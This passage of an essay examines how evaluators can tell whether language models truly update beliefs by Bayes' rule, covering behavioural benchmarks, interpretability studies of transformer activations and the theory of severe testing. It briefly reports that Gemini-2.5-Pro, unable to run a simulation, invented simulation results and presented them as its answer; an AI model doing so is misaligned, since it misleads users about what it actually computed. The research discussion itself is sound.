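These scores measure only choices. After the Bayesian training, the models agreed with the Bayesian Assistant about 80% of the time. Tsvilodub and colleagues tested whether shuffling the evidence changed how often two trained versions of Gemma matched the Bayesian Assistant. It made no significant difference to either, so the version trained on correct choices passed this check too, although it matched the Bayesian Assistant only 69% of the time, compared with 84% for the version with Bayesian training. Qiu and colleagues asked models to rate the user's preferences from 1 to 5, then calculated recommendations from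 the ratings. These were generally better than the recommendations the models made themselves, so part of a model's error on this task may come from turning its beliefs into a choice.

In tests with 500 human users, people didn't always choose the flight that fitted their stated preferences, and some preferences, such as for cheaper flights, were much more common than others. The Bayesian Assistant assumed that people always chose according to their preferences and that all preferences were equally common. The models trained to imitate it were more accurate than it was, so disagreeing with the supposedly correct posterior could be an improvement for these users. The untrained models also did well from the start, though they learned nothing from round to round. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* describes a default of assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option,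 which works quite well when most people do.

### Proteins that don't exist

Filbry and colleagues tested whether newer models could calculate a posterior when they had all the necessary information. They began with their Dutch-book check, which used 30 scenarios based on real forecasting questions. It tested whether a model's probabilities for an event and its opposite added up to 100%, whether the model rated a broader event at least as probable as a narrower one, and whether rewording a question changed its answer.

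In separate conversations, Gemini-2.5-Pro gave a probability of 35% that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026 and 88% that it would not. These add up to 123%, when they should add up to 100%. It also gave a higher probability to Russia controlling at least 75% of the Donbas by a certain date than to Russia controlling at least 70% by then. Such inconsistencies were much rarer within a single conversation, which is how the researchers ran the updating tests.

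One of those tests was Twenty Questions, in which a model tries to identify an animal by asking yes/no questions. It keeps a list of possible animals and, after each answer, judges how well each animal fits everything it has learned so far. Filbry and colleagues compared these judgments with a posterior they calculated from the model's own probabilities for each separate answer, such as how likely an otter is to get a "yes" to "Does it swim?" This part therefore tests self-consistency, so a model that believed otters can't swim could pass it.

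ProteinWorld provides a known correct posterior to test a model against. Each of the five main test worlds had eight invented proteins, eight hidden attributes and six experiments. The prompt gave the prior distribution of every attribute for every protein, and what each experiment measured. The names and numbers were new, so a model couldn't have memorised the answers. The test also avoids the selection problem, because the prompt always includes an experiment's result, whatever it is.

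To measure how far a model's answer was from the correct posterior, the researchers used the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*:

divergence = sum over proteins of correct probability × log (correct probability ÷ reported probability)

The measure is zero when the model's distribution matches the correct posterior, and becomes very large if the model almost rules out a protein that is still quite probable. Filbry and colleagues chose this direction of the measure because a scientist who wrongly discards a hypothesis may never return to it.

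In the simple version, each experiment reveals one attribute exactly. A smaller example has four proteins with equal priors and a measured value of −1.4657. The correct posterior is 0.967 for Xylocorein, 0.033 for Nebulase and practically zero for the other two. Gemma-4-31B, answering without reasoning first, gave 0.643 and 0.357. It ranked the proteins correctly but treated evidence that favours Xylocorein over Nebulase by 29 to 1 as if the ratio were only 1.8 to 1. With reasoning turned on, it gave 0.967 and 0.033.

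The full results show the same contrast:

| Task | Models | Method | Match with correct posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Gemma-4-31B, Gemma-4-26B, Qwen-3.6-35B, Qwen-2.5-32B, Phi-4 | No reasoning | Poor after a few experiments |
| Simple | Gemma-4-31B, Gemma-4-26B, Qwen-3.6-35B | Reasoning | Nearly exact after any number of experiments |
| Hard | Gemini-2.5-Pro | Reasoning | Poor |
| Hard | Gemini-2.5-Pro | Reasoning and code | Nearly exact |

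Reasoning also helped in Twenty Questions, where Gemma-4-31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. In the simple protein task, the remaining errors were arithmetic mistakes or answers cut off when they ran out of space. The models often reached the right answer early, then used thousands of tokens rechecking it.

In the hard version, attributes depend on one another and experiments are noisy, so no simple formula gives the likelihoods. The usual solution is to simulate many cases. The next table shows Gemini-2.5-Pro's answers in a four-protein example after two experiments, and the resulting divergence.

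| Protein | Correct | Reasoning only | Told not to simulate | Reasoning and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 0.360 | 0.102 | 0.546 | 0.372 |
| Glycorectin | 0.216 | 0.008 | 0.454 | 0.214 |
| Luminase | 0.162 | 0.043 | 0.000 | 0.148 |
| Somatoplexin | 0.261 | 0.847 | 0.000 | 0.266 |
| Divergence | 0 | 1.1 | 4.9 | Below 0.01 |

With reasoning only, the model correctly chose to simulate the problem, but it couldn't run a simulation and made up the results. When the researchers told it not to simulate, it used the average value of each attribute and ruled out two proteins that had a combined probability of 0.42. With access to Python, it wrote a correct simulation and came very close to the right answer.

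### What wrong beliefs cost in later experiments

Wrong beliefs can also lead a researcher to run the wrong experiments. In ProteinWorld, the next experiment is chosen to maximise expected information gain, the expected reduction in uncertainty, based on the model's current probabilities. Filbry and colleagues ran an exact Bayesian calculation alongside each model, with its experiments chosen using its own probabilities. They compared how much probability each assigned to the true protein.

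Without reasoning, every model ended up more than 30 percentage points behind the exact Bayesian in both the protein task and Twenty Questions, where the weaker models almost never identified the animal. With reasoning, Gemma-4-31B matched the exact Bayesian throughout the simple version of the protein task, and Gemini-2.5-Pro did so in the hard version when it could run code.

The 30 points include two kinds of loss, because a model may choose less informative experiments or draw the wrong conclusion from good ones. To isolate the loss from its choices, an evaluator could give the model's evidence to a second exact Bayesian and compare the probability it assigns to the true protein with the probability assigned by the Bayesian that chose its own experiments. Filbry and colleagues already calculate the correct posterior given the model's evidence, as the standard for their divergence measure,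 so the comparison would need no further runs.

### Passing by explicit calculation

When Gemma-4-31B solves the simple task, it writes out the whole method. It lists the proteins, copies the mean and variance for each, calculates the probability of the measurement under each, multiplies by the prior and divides by the total. Such a pass is good evidence for claim 2. The evaluator generated the worlds at random, so a program that had only stored answers would fail.

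The certificate has to state how the system reached its answers, because the same model fails without reasoning. For the hard task, it also has to state that the system used Python. Gemini-2.5-Pro recognised the problem and wrote a Python program, which did the updating. Someone who relied on the certificate but used the model without Python could get invented simulation results.

Even when the system keeps its tools, a larger gap remains between the test and ordinary research. ProteinWorld gives the model a prior, a full set of likelihoods and a request for a posterior, which leaves little doubt that the task calls for Bayes' rule. A research assistant usually learns only that a reaction gave a low yield or that a colleague couldn't repeat a result. It has to notice that this bears on a hypothesis, then judge how much more probable the result would be if the hypothesis were false than if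 it were true. A system could do every calculation in ProteinWorld correctly and still be bad at this. Akke and colleagues found that other models overreacted in tasks that didn't state the likelihoods. Those models could have overreacted because they misunderstood the experiments, an error that ProteinWorld removes by supplying the likelihoods.

An evaluator who withholds the likelihoods may no longer know the correct answer. Suppose she shows the system ten of a newspaper's past reports, eight of them right, instead of saying that the newspaper is right 80% of the time. The newspaper then reports that a claim with a prior of 0.5 is true. If the system started by treating every level of accuracy as equally likely, its posterior should be 0.75. If it started by treating newspapers as fairly reliable, 0.8 or more could be correct. With 800 correct reports out of 1,000, the first assumption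 gives 0.799, and almost any other reasonable one gives nearly the same number. The evaluator can therefore use a long record to test the system without stating the likelihoods and still know roughly what the answer should be.

She could also give the system a decision that depends on how much it trusts the newspaper, without asking for a probability. If the system gives the correct posterior when asked but makes the wrong decision, it can apply Bayes' rule on request but may not do so in ordinary use.

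## From matching behaviour to the mechanism inside

When Gemma-4-31B solved the simple protein task, it wrote out its calculation, so Filbry and colleagues could see that it multiplied priors by likelihoods. Most answers don't include the calculation. The certification argument's mechanism premise would let an evaluator conclude from the answers alone that a system performs Bayesian inference internally.

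### Three programs that agree on a test

Suppose a source that is right 80% of the time reports that a claim is true. An evaluator tests three programs on claims with priors of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and all three give the correct posteriors.

- The *multiplier* carries out the calculation in Bayes' rule.
- The *curve* calculates 0.2118 + 1.6176p − 0.8824p², where p is the prior. Its designer chose the constants to fit the three correct answers.
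- The *table* stores the three priors with their posteriors. Given any other prior, it returns the posterior for the nearest one it has.

| Prior | In the test? | Multiplier | Curve | Table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Yes | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | Yes | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 | Yes | 0.941 | 0.941 | 0.941 |
| 0.4 | No | 0.727 | 0.718 | 0.8 |
| 0.01 | No | 0.039 | 0.228 | 0.5 |

At a prior of 0.4, which lies between the tested values, the curve is off by one percentage point, but at 0.01 it gives nearly six times the correct value.

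The curve is a crude case of *amortised inference*, in which a system learns a direct route from the evidence to the posterior. Most of the computation happens during training, so each later answer takes little. A neural network can learn a far more flexible curve than this one. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, explain why it might come close to Bayes' rule. If a network trains on many tasks drawn from a prior, and is penalised for giving low probability to what happens next, then exactly Bayesian predictions achieve the lowest possible average penalty. Because this theorem holds for any kind of network, it doesn't show how a particular network reaches its answers. It gives a reason to expect Bayesian answers on the kind of data the network trained on, but not on other data.

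Dasgupta, Schulz and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Learning to Infer*, propose that people amortise too. If a learner with limited capacity has mostly seen problems where the evidence was decisive and the prior hardly mattered, it learns a shortcut that neglects priors. It then does well on familiar problems but makes a recognisable mistake on problems where the prior matters.

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Ned Block (1981) imagined a machine that works like the table. It stores every sensible conversation up to a certain length and picks its next reply by looking up the conversation so far. Philosophers call it Blockhead. It would pass any conversational test of intelligence that fits within that length, but Block thought it had about as much intelligence as a toaster. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it.

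### Marr's levels and the "as if" dispute

In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can explain a system that processes information. The computational level covers what problem the system solves and what the right answer is. The algorithmic level covers the representations and steps that lead to the answer, and the implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps. Claims 1 and 2 concern outputs, so they belong to the computational level. Claim 3 belongs to the algorithmic level, where the multiplier, the curve and the table differ.

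Psychologists have long argued about how far behavioural evidence supports conclusions about mechanism. Many experiments find that people perceive, reason or move roughly as a Bayesian would. Bowers and Davis (2012) object in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience* that researchers can adjust the priors, the likelihoods and the costs of errors until almost any behaviour looks optimal. This is the same problem that misspecified Bayesians pose. They add that simpler non-Bayesian theories often predict the data as well. They accept mathematical work showing how groups of neurons could compute posteriors, but find little evidence that neurons do so.

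Griffiths, Chater and colleagues replied in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs* (2012) that this misdescribes the models' purpose. They argued that a Bayesian model usually explains why a behaviour makes sense, given the problem a person faces. It describes people as if they applied Bayes' rule, without claiming that anything in their heads does so, and researchers should judge it against specific rivals. Bowers and Davis answered in *Is That What Bayesians Believe?* (2012) that many researchers do write as though they were describing algorithms and neurons. If those researchers mean only that people behave as if they applied Bayes' rule, Bowers and Davis think many readers have misunderstood them.

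This exchange gives the mechanism premise little support, whichever side argued better. The defenders of Bayesian models protect them by declining to infer the mechanism from the behaviour, but an evaluator needs that inference for claim 3.

### Heuristics with very strong priors

*Heuristics as Bayesian Inference under Extreme Priors* (Parpart, Jones and Love, 2018) shows that even finding a simple rule of thumb inside a system may not refute claim 3.

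One example is *tallying*. Someone who wants to know which of two cities is larger might count the signs in favour of each, such as being a capital or having a university, and choose the city with more, giving every sign the same weight. A Bayesian statistician would instead start with a prior over the weights and estimate them from data on other cities. Suppose she is certain that each sign points towards the larger city, but expects all the weights to be close to zero. As she tightens this prior, the data have less influence and the estimated weights shrink towards zero, with the ratio between any two of them approaching 1. In the limit only the number of signs matters, so she chooses the same city as someone who tallies.

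Parpart and colleagues similarly derive another heuristic, take-the-best, as a limit. A person using it looks only at the most reliable sign that distinguishes the two cities. In all their simulations, priors of intermediate strength predicted better than the heuristics. The heuristics therefore seem to succeed because they approximate a sensible prior, not because ignoring information is good in itself.

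An evaluator who found a tally inside a system would therefore still not know whether the system had a strong prior or no prior. She could test this by showing it thousands of cases in which one sign predicts nothing. A Bayesian with a strong but not infinitely strong prior would eventually stop counting that sign, while a program that only tallies would keep counting it.

### Is the right output enough?

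Functionalists hold that what makes something a belief or an inference is what it does, whatever it is made of. On the least demanding version of this view, updating by Bayes' rule just means giving the right posterior for each prior and signal. A network need not multiply a prior by a likelihood to do this, just as a person using a slide rule multiplies numbers by adding lengths. Many functionalists also require internal states that play the right causal roles. But the least demanding version is the one that would support the mechanism premise, because it requires only the right posteriors, not a particular internal process.

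The functionalist reply saves the premise only if "each prior and signal" includes priors and signals that weren't tested. The multiplier, the curve and the table give the same outputs on the three tested priors but not over the whole range, so a lean functionalist should say that only the multiplier updates by Bayes' rule. The three-prior test didn't show which program the evaluator had. The functionalist has replaced a question about how the system works inside with one about its behaviour on untested inputs, and passing the test doesn't answer that question either.

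Testing many inputs can still exclude some mechanisms. A table with an answer for every series of 100 "true" and "false" signals would need 2¹⁰⁰ entries, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, which no computer could hold. If the evaluator draws long series at random and the system keeps giving the right posterior, it isn't using such a table. But this test can't exclude a shortcut. If the signals are independent and equally reliable, the system needs only the number of "true" signals minus the number of "false" ones, so a table with 201 entries covers every series of up to 100 signals. To exclude this shortcut, the evaluator would have to vary something it ignores, such as the reliability of individual signals.

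### Comparing the internal states of two machines

An evaluator who can open the system can also compare its internal states with those of a Bayesian. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) made an early attempt in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*. They trained LSTMs, networks that read one input at a time and keep a memory, on 14 kinds of task for which they could calculate the best possible behaviour. In ten, the network predicted the next observation, such as the flip of a coin with unknown bias. In the other four, it chose repeatedly between two slot machines with unknown payouts. Each episode lasted 20 steps and used a new coin or new machines, so the network had to learn within the episode. After training, its behaviour was almost indistinguishable from that of an exact Bayesian.

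To compare the internal states of the trained networks and the Bayesian agent, Mikulik and colleagues used the idea of *simulation* from computer science. One machine simulates another if the second machine's states can be translated into the first's so that, given the same inputs, the two machines stay in matching states and give the same outputs. The researchers trained a small network to find the best translation in each direction. The Bayesian agent simulated the trained networks very well, but the networks did not always simulate the Bayesian agent accurately.

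The likely reason is that the networks kept information that the Bayesian discards. For a coin, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads put the Bayesian in the same state, two heads and one tail. A network may end up in a different state for each sequence, and no translation can map the Bayesian's one state to both.

In a control experiment on the slot machines, the states of *untrained* networks often matched the Bayesian's about as well as those of trained ones. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that a large random network gives almost every history its own state. A flexible translator could then recover the history from the state, and the correct belief from the history. So one can sometimes read a posterior out of a system that never learned to calculate one.

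### Belief states in transformers

Language models are *transformers*, which process all the earlier symbols in parallel and use a mechanism called attention to move information between positions. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) looked for posteriors inside small transformers. They generated training data from hidden Markov models, which jump at random between hidden states and emit symbols as they go. They trained each transformer only to predict the next symbol. To predict as well as possible, it would need to track a probability for each hidden state and update these probabilities by Bayes' rule after every symbol.

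One process had three hidden states, so every belief about them is a point in a triangle, and the beliefs that a Bayesian could reach form a fractal. Shai and colleagues recorded the transformer's *activations*, the numbers that pass between its layers, and used linear regression to predict the correct belief from them. The fractal appeared in the 64-dimensional activations of the last layer. It emerged gradually over training, and it remained when they fitted the regression to 20% of the inputs and checked it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the fractal disappeared, which suggests that the regression was not flexible enough to produce the shape from noise.

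A second process emitted two random bits and then a third bit that depended on both. A Bayesian observing this process can hold 36 different beliefs, many of which imply the same prediction for the next symbol. The transformer's activations distinguished even beliefs that implied the same prediction, so it stored more than it needed to predict the next symbol. Distances between beliefs in the activations matched distances between the correct beliefs with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-symbol predictions. Shai and colleagues found this pattern only when they combined the activations of all the layers, so an evaluator who looked only at the last layer would have missed it.

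These results are good evidence that the correct posterior is *available* in the activations. They leave open how it got there.

### A Bayesian answer by non-Bayesian steps

Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out the steps for transformers with a single layer, trained on the same family of three-state processes. Bayes' rule is recursive, since each posterior becomes the next prior. Attention can't work recursively within one layer, because it handles all the earlier symbols at once. What it does instead is add up a separate correction for each symbol:

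partial update = starting belief + sum over symbols of (belief given that symbol alone − starting belief)

The partial update adds the same amount for each identical report, which breaks Bayes' rule. For a source that is right 80% of the time and a claim with a prior of 0.5, one "true" report raises the belief by 0.3, so the partial update gives 0.8 after one report, 1.1 after two and 1.4 after three. The correct posteriors are 0.8, 0.941 and 0.985, and no probability can exceed 1. But if a later step converts 1.1 to 0.941 and 1.4 to 0.985, the final answer is right every time. In the trained transformers, the part of the layer that follows attention performs a conversion of this kind. Piotrowski and colleagues found one fractal after attention, which matched their formula over the middle of the range of processes they tried, and a different one at the end of the layer, which matched the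 Bayesian beliefs.

Their theory also made predictions that could have failed. The hidden state changes over time, so older symbols should count for less. For one process, the theory gives a factor of 0.55 for each step back, and the trained attention weights followed that curve closely. For some other processes, the influence of a symbol should alternate between positive and negative. A single attention head can't produce this pattern because its weights are never negative. Transformers with one head did worse on these processes, and adding a second head fixed the problem.

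Whether this transformer satisfies claim 3 depends on which programs count as implementing Bayes' rule. It does not if the program must multiply a prior by a likelihood at each step, but it could if the slide rule counts. Either way, the evaluator has learned something about the system that she would not have learned from its answers, including which processes it will handle badly.

### Small transformers with exactly known posteriors

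Agarwal and colleagues built what they call Bayesian wind tunnels, tasks with a known posterior and far too many possible cases to memorise. In one task, a random rule pairs each of 20 inputs with a different output. A transformer sees the pairs one at a time and has to predict the output for a new input. The correct prediction gives equal probability to every output that hasn't appeared yet. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible rules, too many for the transformer to store in its 2.67 million parameters.

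Agarwal and colleagues mainly measured *entropy*, which describes how spread out a set of probabilities is. The transformer's entropy differed from the correct value by 0.003 bits on average. Entropy alone is a weak check, because an agent that gives a yes-or-no event a probability of 0.2 instead of 0.8 still has the right entropy. They also compared the full distributions and found a total variation distance of 0.027 for new inputs, on a scale from 0 to 1.

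There are too many possible rules for the transformer to be using a lookup table, but this doesn't show that it weighs hypotheses against one another. Spreading the probability evenly over the outputs not yet seen is a simple procedure that gives the correct posterior at every step. In a comparison of architectures, an LSTM did almost as well as a transformer on this task, with an error of 0.009 bits compared with the transformer's 0.007.

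The second task is harder to solve with a shortcut. The data came from hidden Markov models with five hidden states, and each series had new probabilities, which the transformer read at the start. To predict well, a model had to carry a belief forward from step to step. The LSTM failed at this task, with an error of 0.411 bits. Agarwal and colleagues trained the transformers on series of 20 steps and tested them on longer ones. They also trained a variant with attention switched off in the top two layers.

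| Steps in the series | Full transformer: error in bits | Variant: error in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (as in training) | 0.000075 | 0.0016 |
| 30 | 0.0125 | 0.555 |
| 50 | 0.0288 | 1.79 |

An evaluator who tested only 20-step series and accepted errors below 0.01 bits would pass both systems. At 50 steps the variant is useless, because even complete uncertainty among five symbols is only 2.32 bits.

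The full transformer's error grows smoothly with length and doesn't jump at step 21. Agarwal and colleagues take this as strong evidence that it learned a general recursive method and not a calculation tied to 20 steps. That seems fair when comparing it with the variant. But its error at 50 steps is still nearly 400 times its error at 20, and a program running the exact algorithm would show no such growth, so the transformer may instead have learned a good approximation that gradually becomes less accurate with length.

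Two systems can also perform about equally well using different mechanisms. Mamba, an architecture without attention, had an error of 0.024 bits on this task, compared with 0.049 for a transformer in the same comparison. Mamba's internal states formed five clusters, one for each hidden state, and Agarwal and colleagues describe its mechanism as qualitatively different from the transformer's.

They explicitly use "Bayesian inference" to describe the function from inputs to outputs, which makes their claim a form of claim 2. They also report some evidence about the mechanism. For example, removing any one layer of the pairing transformer raised its error more than tenfold. This shows that every layer is needed, but a network that calculated the answer quite differently might be just as fragile.

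These results prove that a transformer can learn to produce nearly exact posteriors. But each of these networks trained on a single task, with unlimited fresh examples from the same process that generated the test. A large language model learns from text that no single known process generated, and nobody can calculate the correct posterior for most of it. Piotrowski and colleagues likewise limit their conclusions to small transformers and one family of processes. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) describes a mechanism for accumulating evidence that carries over from one context to another, which is a step towards generality, but again in small models.

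### Reading a belief and changing it

For large models, researchers have to look for the same signs without expecting an exact match. In *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) gave several large models prompts with up to eight labelled words, such as "happy is positive", for which they had calculated a Bayesian answer. They then found the direction along which the last layer's activations varied most. In Qwen2.5-7B, the position along this direction correlated at 0.79 with the entropy of the Bayesian answer, and it moved steadily as the prompt supplied more examples. Shuffling the labels removed this movement. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which compresses the information that attention uses, the correlation was only 0.03.

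A correlation of 0.79 shows that researchers can decode the model's uncertainty from its activations, but not that the model uses that signal. A car's speedometer tracks its speed closely, but disconnecting it doesn't slow the car down. To find out whether the model uses the signal, researchers have to change the signal and see whether the output changes.

Agarwal and colleagues removed the uncertainty direction from five layers of Pythia-410M at once. The direction's correlation with the model's uncertainty fell from 0.27 to 0.07, but the error of the model's answers and their correlation with the Bayesian answer both changed by less than 1%. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the direction is a "representational trace" of inference and not the part that performs it. The model may also keep the same information elsewhere. In either case, an evaluator who had stopped at decoding would have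 wrongly concluded that the model's answers depend on this direction.

The most complete study of this kind is by Tsvilodub and colleagues, who examined the internals of the two versions of Gemma 2 9B from the flight task, one with Bayesian training and the other trained on correct choices. In both versions, they could decode a belief about the user's tastes from the middle layers onward. This belief was closer to the correct posterior in the version with Bayesian training. They could decode almost nothing from the model without extra training.

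The researchers then replaced part of the activations with an average pattern for a particular taste, such as a strong preference for cheap flights. If a model uses its belief, its recommendation should change when the new belief calls for a different flight and stay the same otherwise. The version with Bayesian training did this with a balanced accuracy of 0.77, and the version trained on correct choices scored 0.52, where 0.5 is chance. A random change of the same size had almost no effect. Both versions had passed the behavioural check of shuffling the evidence, and both contained a readable belief, but only the version with Bayesian training clearly used it.

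Tsvilodub and colleagues could still decode the belief in the top layers, but changing it there had no effect on the recommendation, presumably because the model had already used it. They also had to change eight layers and 33 tokens at once, because no single place held the belief.

Tsvilodub and colleagues tested how well each version turned beliefs into choices by feeding its decoded beliefs into the exact Bayesian formula for choosing a flight. For the version with Bayesian training, the formula's choices agreed with the Bayesian Assistant only two percentage points more often than the model's own recommendations did. For the other version the difference was nine points, so its beliefs contained information that its recommendations didn't use. The researchers conclude that Bayesian training makes a model as Bayesian as its beliefs allow, but "not a genuine Bayesian decision maker".

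*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) also finds a modest causal link between large models' internal beliefs and their behaviour. In about 70% of trials, changing a model's belief about its opponent in a repeated game moved its strategy closer to what it would have been had the belief been true. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) finds that Llama 3.2's beliefs about a series of numbers lie on curved surfaces in its activations, and that interventions that follow the curve work better than those that move in a straight line. A modest effect could therefore mean that the model makes little use of its belief or that the researcher changed the activations in the wrong direction.

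### Testing the update itself

Most of these interventions test the step from belief to action. Whether a system updates by Bayes' rule depends on the earlier step, from prior and evidence to posterior, and little is known about how large models perform it. To find out whether their model updates its belief after each round or gathers all the evidence at the end, Tsvilodub and colleagues blocked the paths that information would need for one method or the other. The model's agreement with the Bayesian Assistant fell from 84% to 68% when only the all-at-once method was possible, and to 56% when only the round-by-round method was. The model seems to favour gathering the evidence at the end, but neither method accounts for its behaviour. Tsvilodub and colleagues say that how it forms its beliefs remains an open question.

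The usual tool for such questions is *activation patching*, in which a researcher copies activations from one run of a model into another and measures the effect on the output. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) shows that patching one place at a time generally can't detect how two places interact, and in Bayes' rule the prior and the evidence interact. Suppose a model's answer is 0.5 with no evidence. Patching in a prior of 0.8 raises its answer by 0.3, and so does patching in a "true" signal that is right 80% of the time. A system that applies Bayes' rule and one that adds the two effects would both give these results. They differ only when the researcher patches both at once, because Bayes' rule gives 0.941 while adding gives 1.1, which is too high to be a probability.

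In 171 of 185 runs on GPT-2 small, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, the interaction predicted by the network's wiring was more than ten times as visible under joint patching as under single patching. An evaluator could apply the same design to a model's prior and evidence, but she would first have to find where the model stores each one, and in Gemma 2 9B the belief alone was spread over many layers and tokens.

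## How much a passed test should change an evaluator's mind

Few evaluators can trace an update through a large model's activations, so most have to rely on behavioural test results. A pass should raise the probability that a system updates by Bayes' rule more when systems that work in other ways would rarely pass the same test.

### Three explanations of a pass

Suppose an evaluator starts with three equally likely explanations of a system's answers. The system may carry out Bayesian inference in general, it may use a heuristic that agrees with Bayes' rule on familiar questions, or its training may have covered the test's format. She can test the system with familiar questions or with likelihoods it has probably not seen before. The pass rates in the table are illustrative, and each "after" column assumes a pass on that test alone.

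| Explanation | Before | Pass rate, familiar test | After | Pass rate, new likelihoods | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Bayesian inference | 0.33 | 0.95 | 0.34 | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| Heuristic | 0.33 | 0.90 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Training on the format | 0.33 | 0.95 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.21 |

Because the priors are equal, each "after" figure is the pass rate for that explanation divided by the sum of the three pass rates. For general Bayesian inference, this gives 0.95 ÷ 2.80 = 0.34 on the familiar test and 0.90 ÷ 1.40 = 0.64 on the new one. A Bayesian system is slightly less likely to pass the new test, but passing it is much better evidence of Bayesian inference because systems that fit the other two explanations usually fail it.

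Failing the new test would also lower the probability of general Bayesian inference further, to 0.06, compared with 0.25 for failing the familiar test.

More tests of the familiar kind would add little evidence. Even if the results were independent given the explanation, ten passes would raise the probability that the system updates by Bayes' rule only to 0.39. More passes on such tests could never raise it above 0.5, because a system trained on the format passes just as often. Two independent passes on tests with new likelihoods would raise it to 0.86.

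An evaluator can estimate the pass rates by running her test on systems whose workings she knows. The multiplier, the curve and the table all passed the test with three priors, so passing it is not evidence for any one of them over the others.

### Severe tests

*Severe Testing* (Mayo, 2025) sets two requirements for data to support a hypothesis. The data must agree with the hypothesis, and they would very probably have agreed with it less well if it were false. A test that meets the second requirement is severe. In the example, a system trained on the format would fail the familiar test only 5% of the time, so that test is not severe. Such a system would fail the new test 70% of the time, which is much better, but three in ten such systems would still pass.

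Severity measures how thoroughly a test has probed a hypothesis, not how probable the hypothesis is, so an evaluator can use it without having to justify a prior probability of one third for each explanation.

A before-and-after check on yes/no questions has no severity for claim 1, that the outputs fit Bayes' rule under *some* model. If the system's first probability is strictly between 0 and 1, it passes whatever it answers next. Mayo quotes a related remark by the statistician Barnard, that one can always propose the rival hypothesis that things "just had to turn out the way they actually did". Such a hypothesis fits the data perfectly only because someone built it to fit.

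She also warns against comparing a hypothesis with too few rivals. Seeing one white swan refutes the hypothesis that all swans are black, but it is poor evidence that exactly 90% are white. The three explanations above may also leave out a serious rival. Suppose the evaluator adds a fourth, a learned approximation that handles the new likelihoods but breaks down on long series of signals, and that it passes the new test 85% of the time. If all four explanations were equally likely before the test, a pass raises the probability of general Bayesian inference only to 0.90 ÷ 2.25 = 0.40. To rule out the approximation, the evaluator would need a test with longer series.

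van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers (2022), in *A Bayesian perspective on severity*, think that Mayo's account neglects how specific a hypothesis's predictions are. In their view, severity matters because risky predictions raise the evidence a test can be expected to provide. Both accounts favour the new test here. They differ more over what to do once the results are in, because the Bayes factor, the ratio of the data's probabilities under two hypotheses, ignores how severe the test was. Mayo objects that this lets selective reporting produce strong evidence too easily.

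Suppose a developer runs ten independent tests with new likelihoods and reports one that the system passed. A heuristic that passes each test 20% of the time has an 89% chance of passing at least one. A system trained on the format has a 97% chance, and a Bayesian system is almost certain to pass at least one. The report should raise the probability of general Bayesian inference only to 0.35, rather than 0.64. A Bayesian evaluator can reach this figure if she treats the developer's report as her evidence and accounts for how the developer chose which test to report, as she would for a drug company that announces only successful trials. But she has to know how many tests the developer ran.

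### Forecasters who know the test

Economists and statisticians have studied how well someone can do on a test if she knows nothing about the subject but knows how the test works. They call a forecaster informed if she knows the process that generates the outcomes, such as the true chance of rain each day. The tester sees only forecasts and outcomes.

Calibration was the first test shown to be passable without knowing what produces the outcomes. Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, prove that a forecaster who may choose her forecasts partly at random can become calibrated on any series of outcomes. Without randomness, any method she uses will fail on some series. For example, if it rains whenever she gives rain a probability below 0.5 and stays dry otherwise, every forecast is wrong by at least 0.5.

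Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, explain the result as a game between the forecaster and nature. If the forecaster knew nature's strategy for choosing the weather, even a random one, she could be nearly calibrated by calculating the chance of rain each day and reporting it, rounded. The minimax theorem implies that some randomised forecasting strategy does equally well without that knowledge.

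Calibration caught agent B's overconfidence after one signal, but only because B wasn't using such a strategy. The test is also undemanding. If rain falls every second day, a forecaster who always says 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, while one who says 0.9 before each rainy day and 0.1 before each dry day is not, although her forecasts are far more useful. The Brier score, which is the average squared error, correctly favours her, since she scores 0.01 against his 0.25 and lower is better. Foster and Hart, in *Calibeating*, therefore recommend judging expertise by the Brier score. It is the sum of a calibration score and a refinement score, which measures how well the forecaster separates cases that turn out differently.

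The best possible Brier score depends on the process being forecast. For flips of a fair coin, no forecaster can expect to do better than 0.25. An evaluator who doesn't know the process can use the score to compare two forecasters, but can't tell whether either has reached the best possible score.

Calibration is still useful to someone who acts on the forecasts. Foster and Hart (2026) show in *Proper Calibeating* that, for any bounded set of payoffs, someone who treats calibrated forecasts as true would gain almost nothing in the long run by switching to a different action whenever a particular forecast came up. An evaluator could reasonably certify calibration for this purpose without concluding that the forecaster knows anything about the process.

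*The reproducible properties of correct forecasts* (Sandroni, 2003) extends the problem far beyond calibration. Suppose a test ends after a fixed number of outcomes and gives an informed forecaster at least a 95% chance of passing, whatever the true process. Then an uninformed forecaster who knows the test can randomise her forecasts so that she also has at least a 95% chance of passing, on every possible series of outcomes. The argument again uses a game between the forecaster and nature. If nature chose among processes at random and the forecaster knew the odds of each choice, she could report the correct probabilities, because a random choice among processes is itself a process. The test would then have to pass her with at least 95% probability.

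Keeping the test secret doesn't solve this in principle, because the forecaster can treat it as a random mixture of tests she knows.

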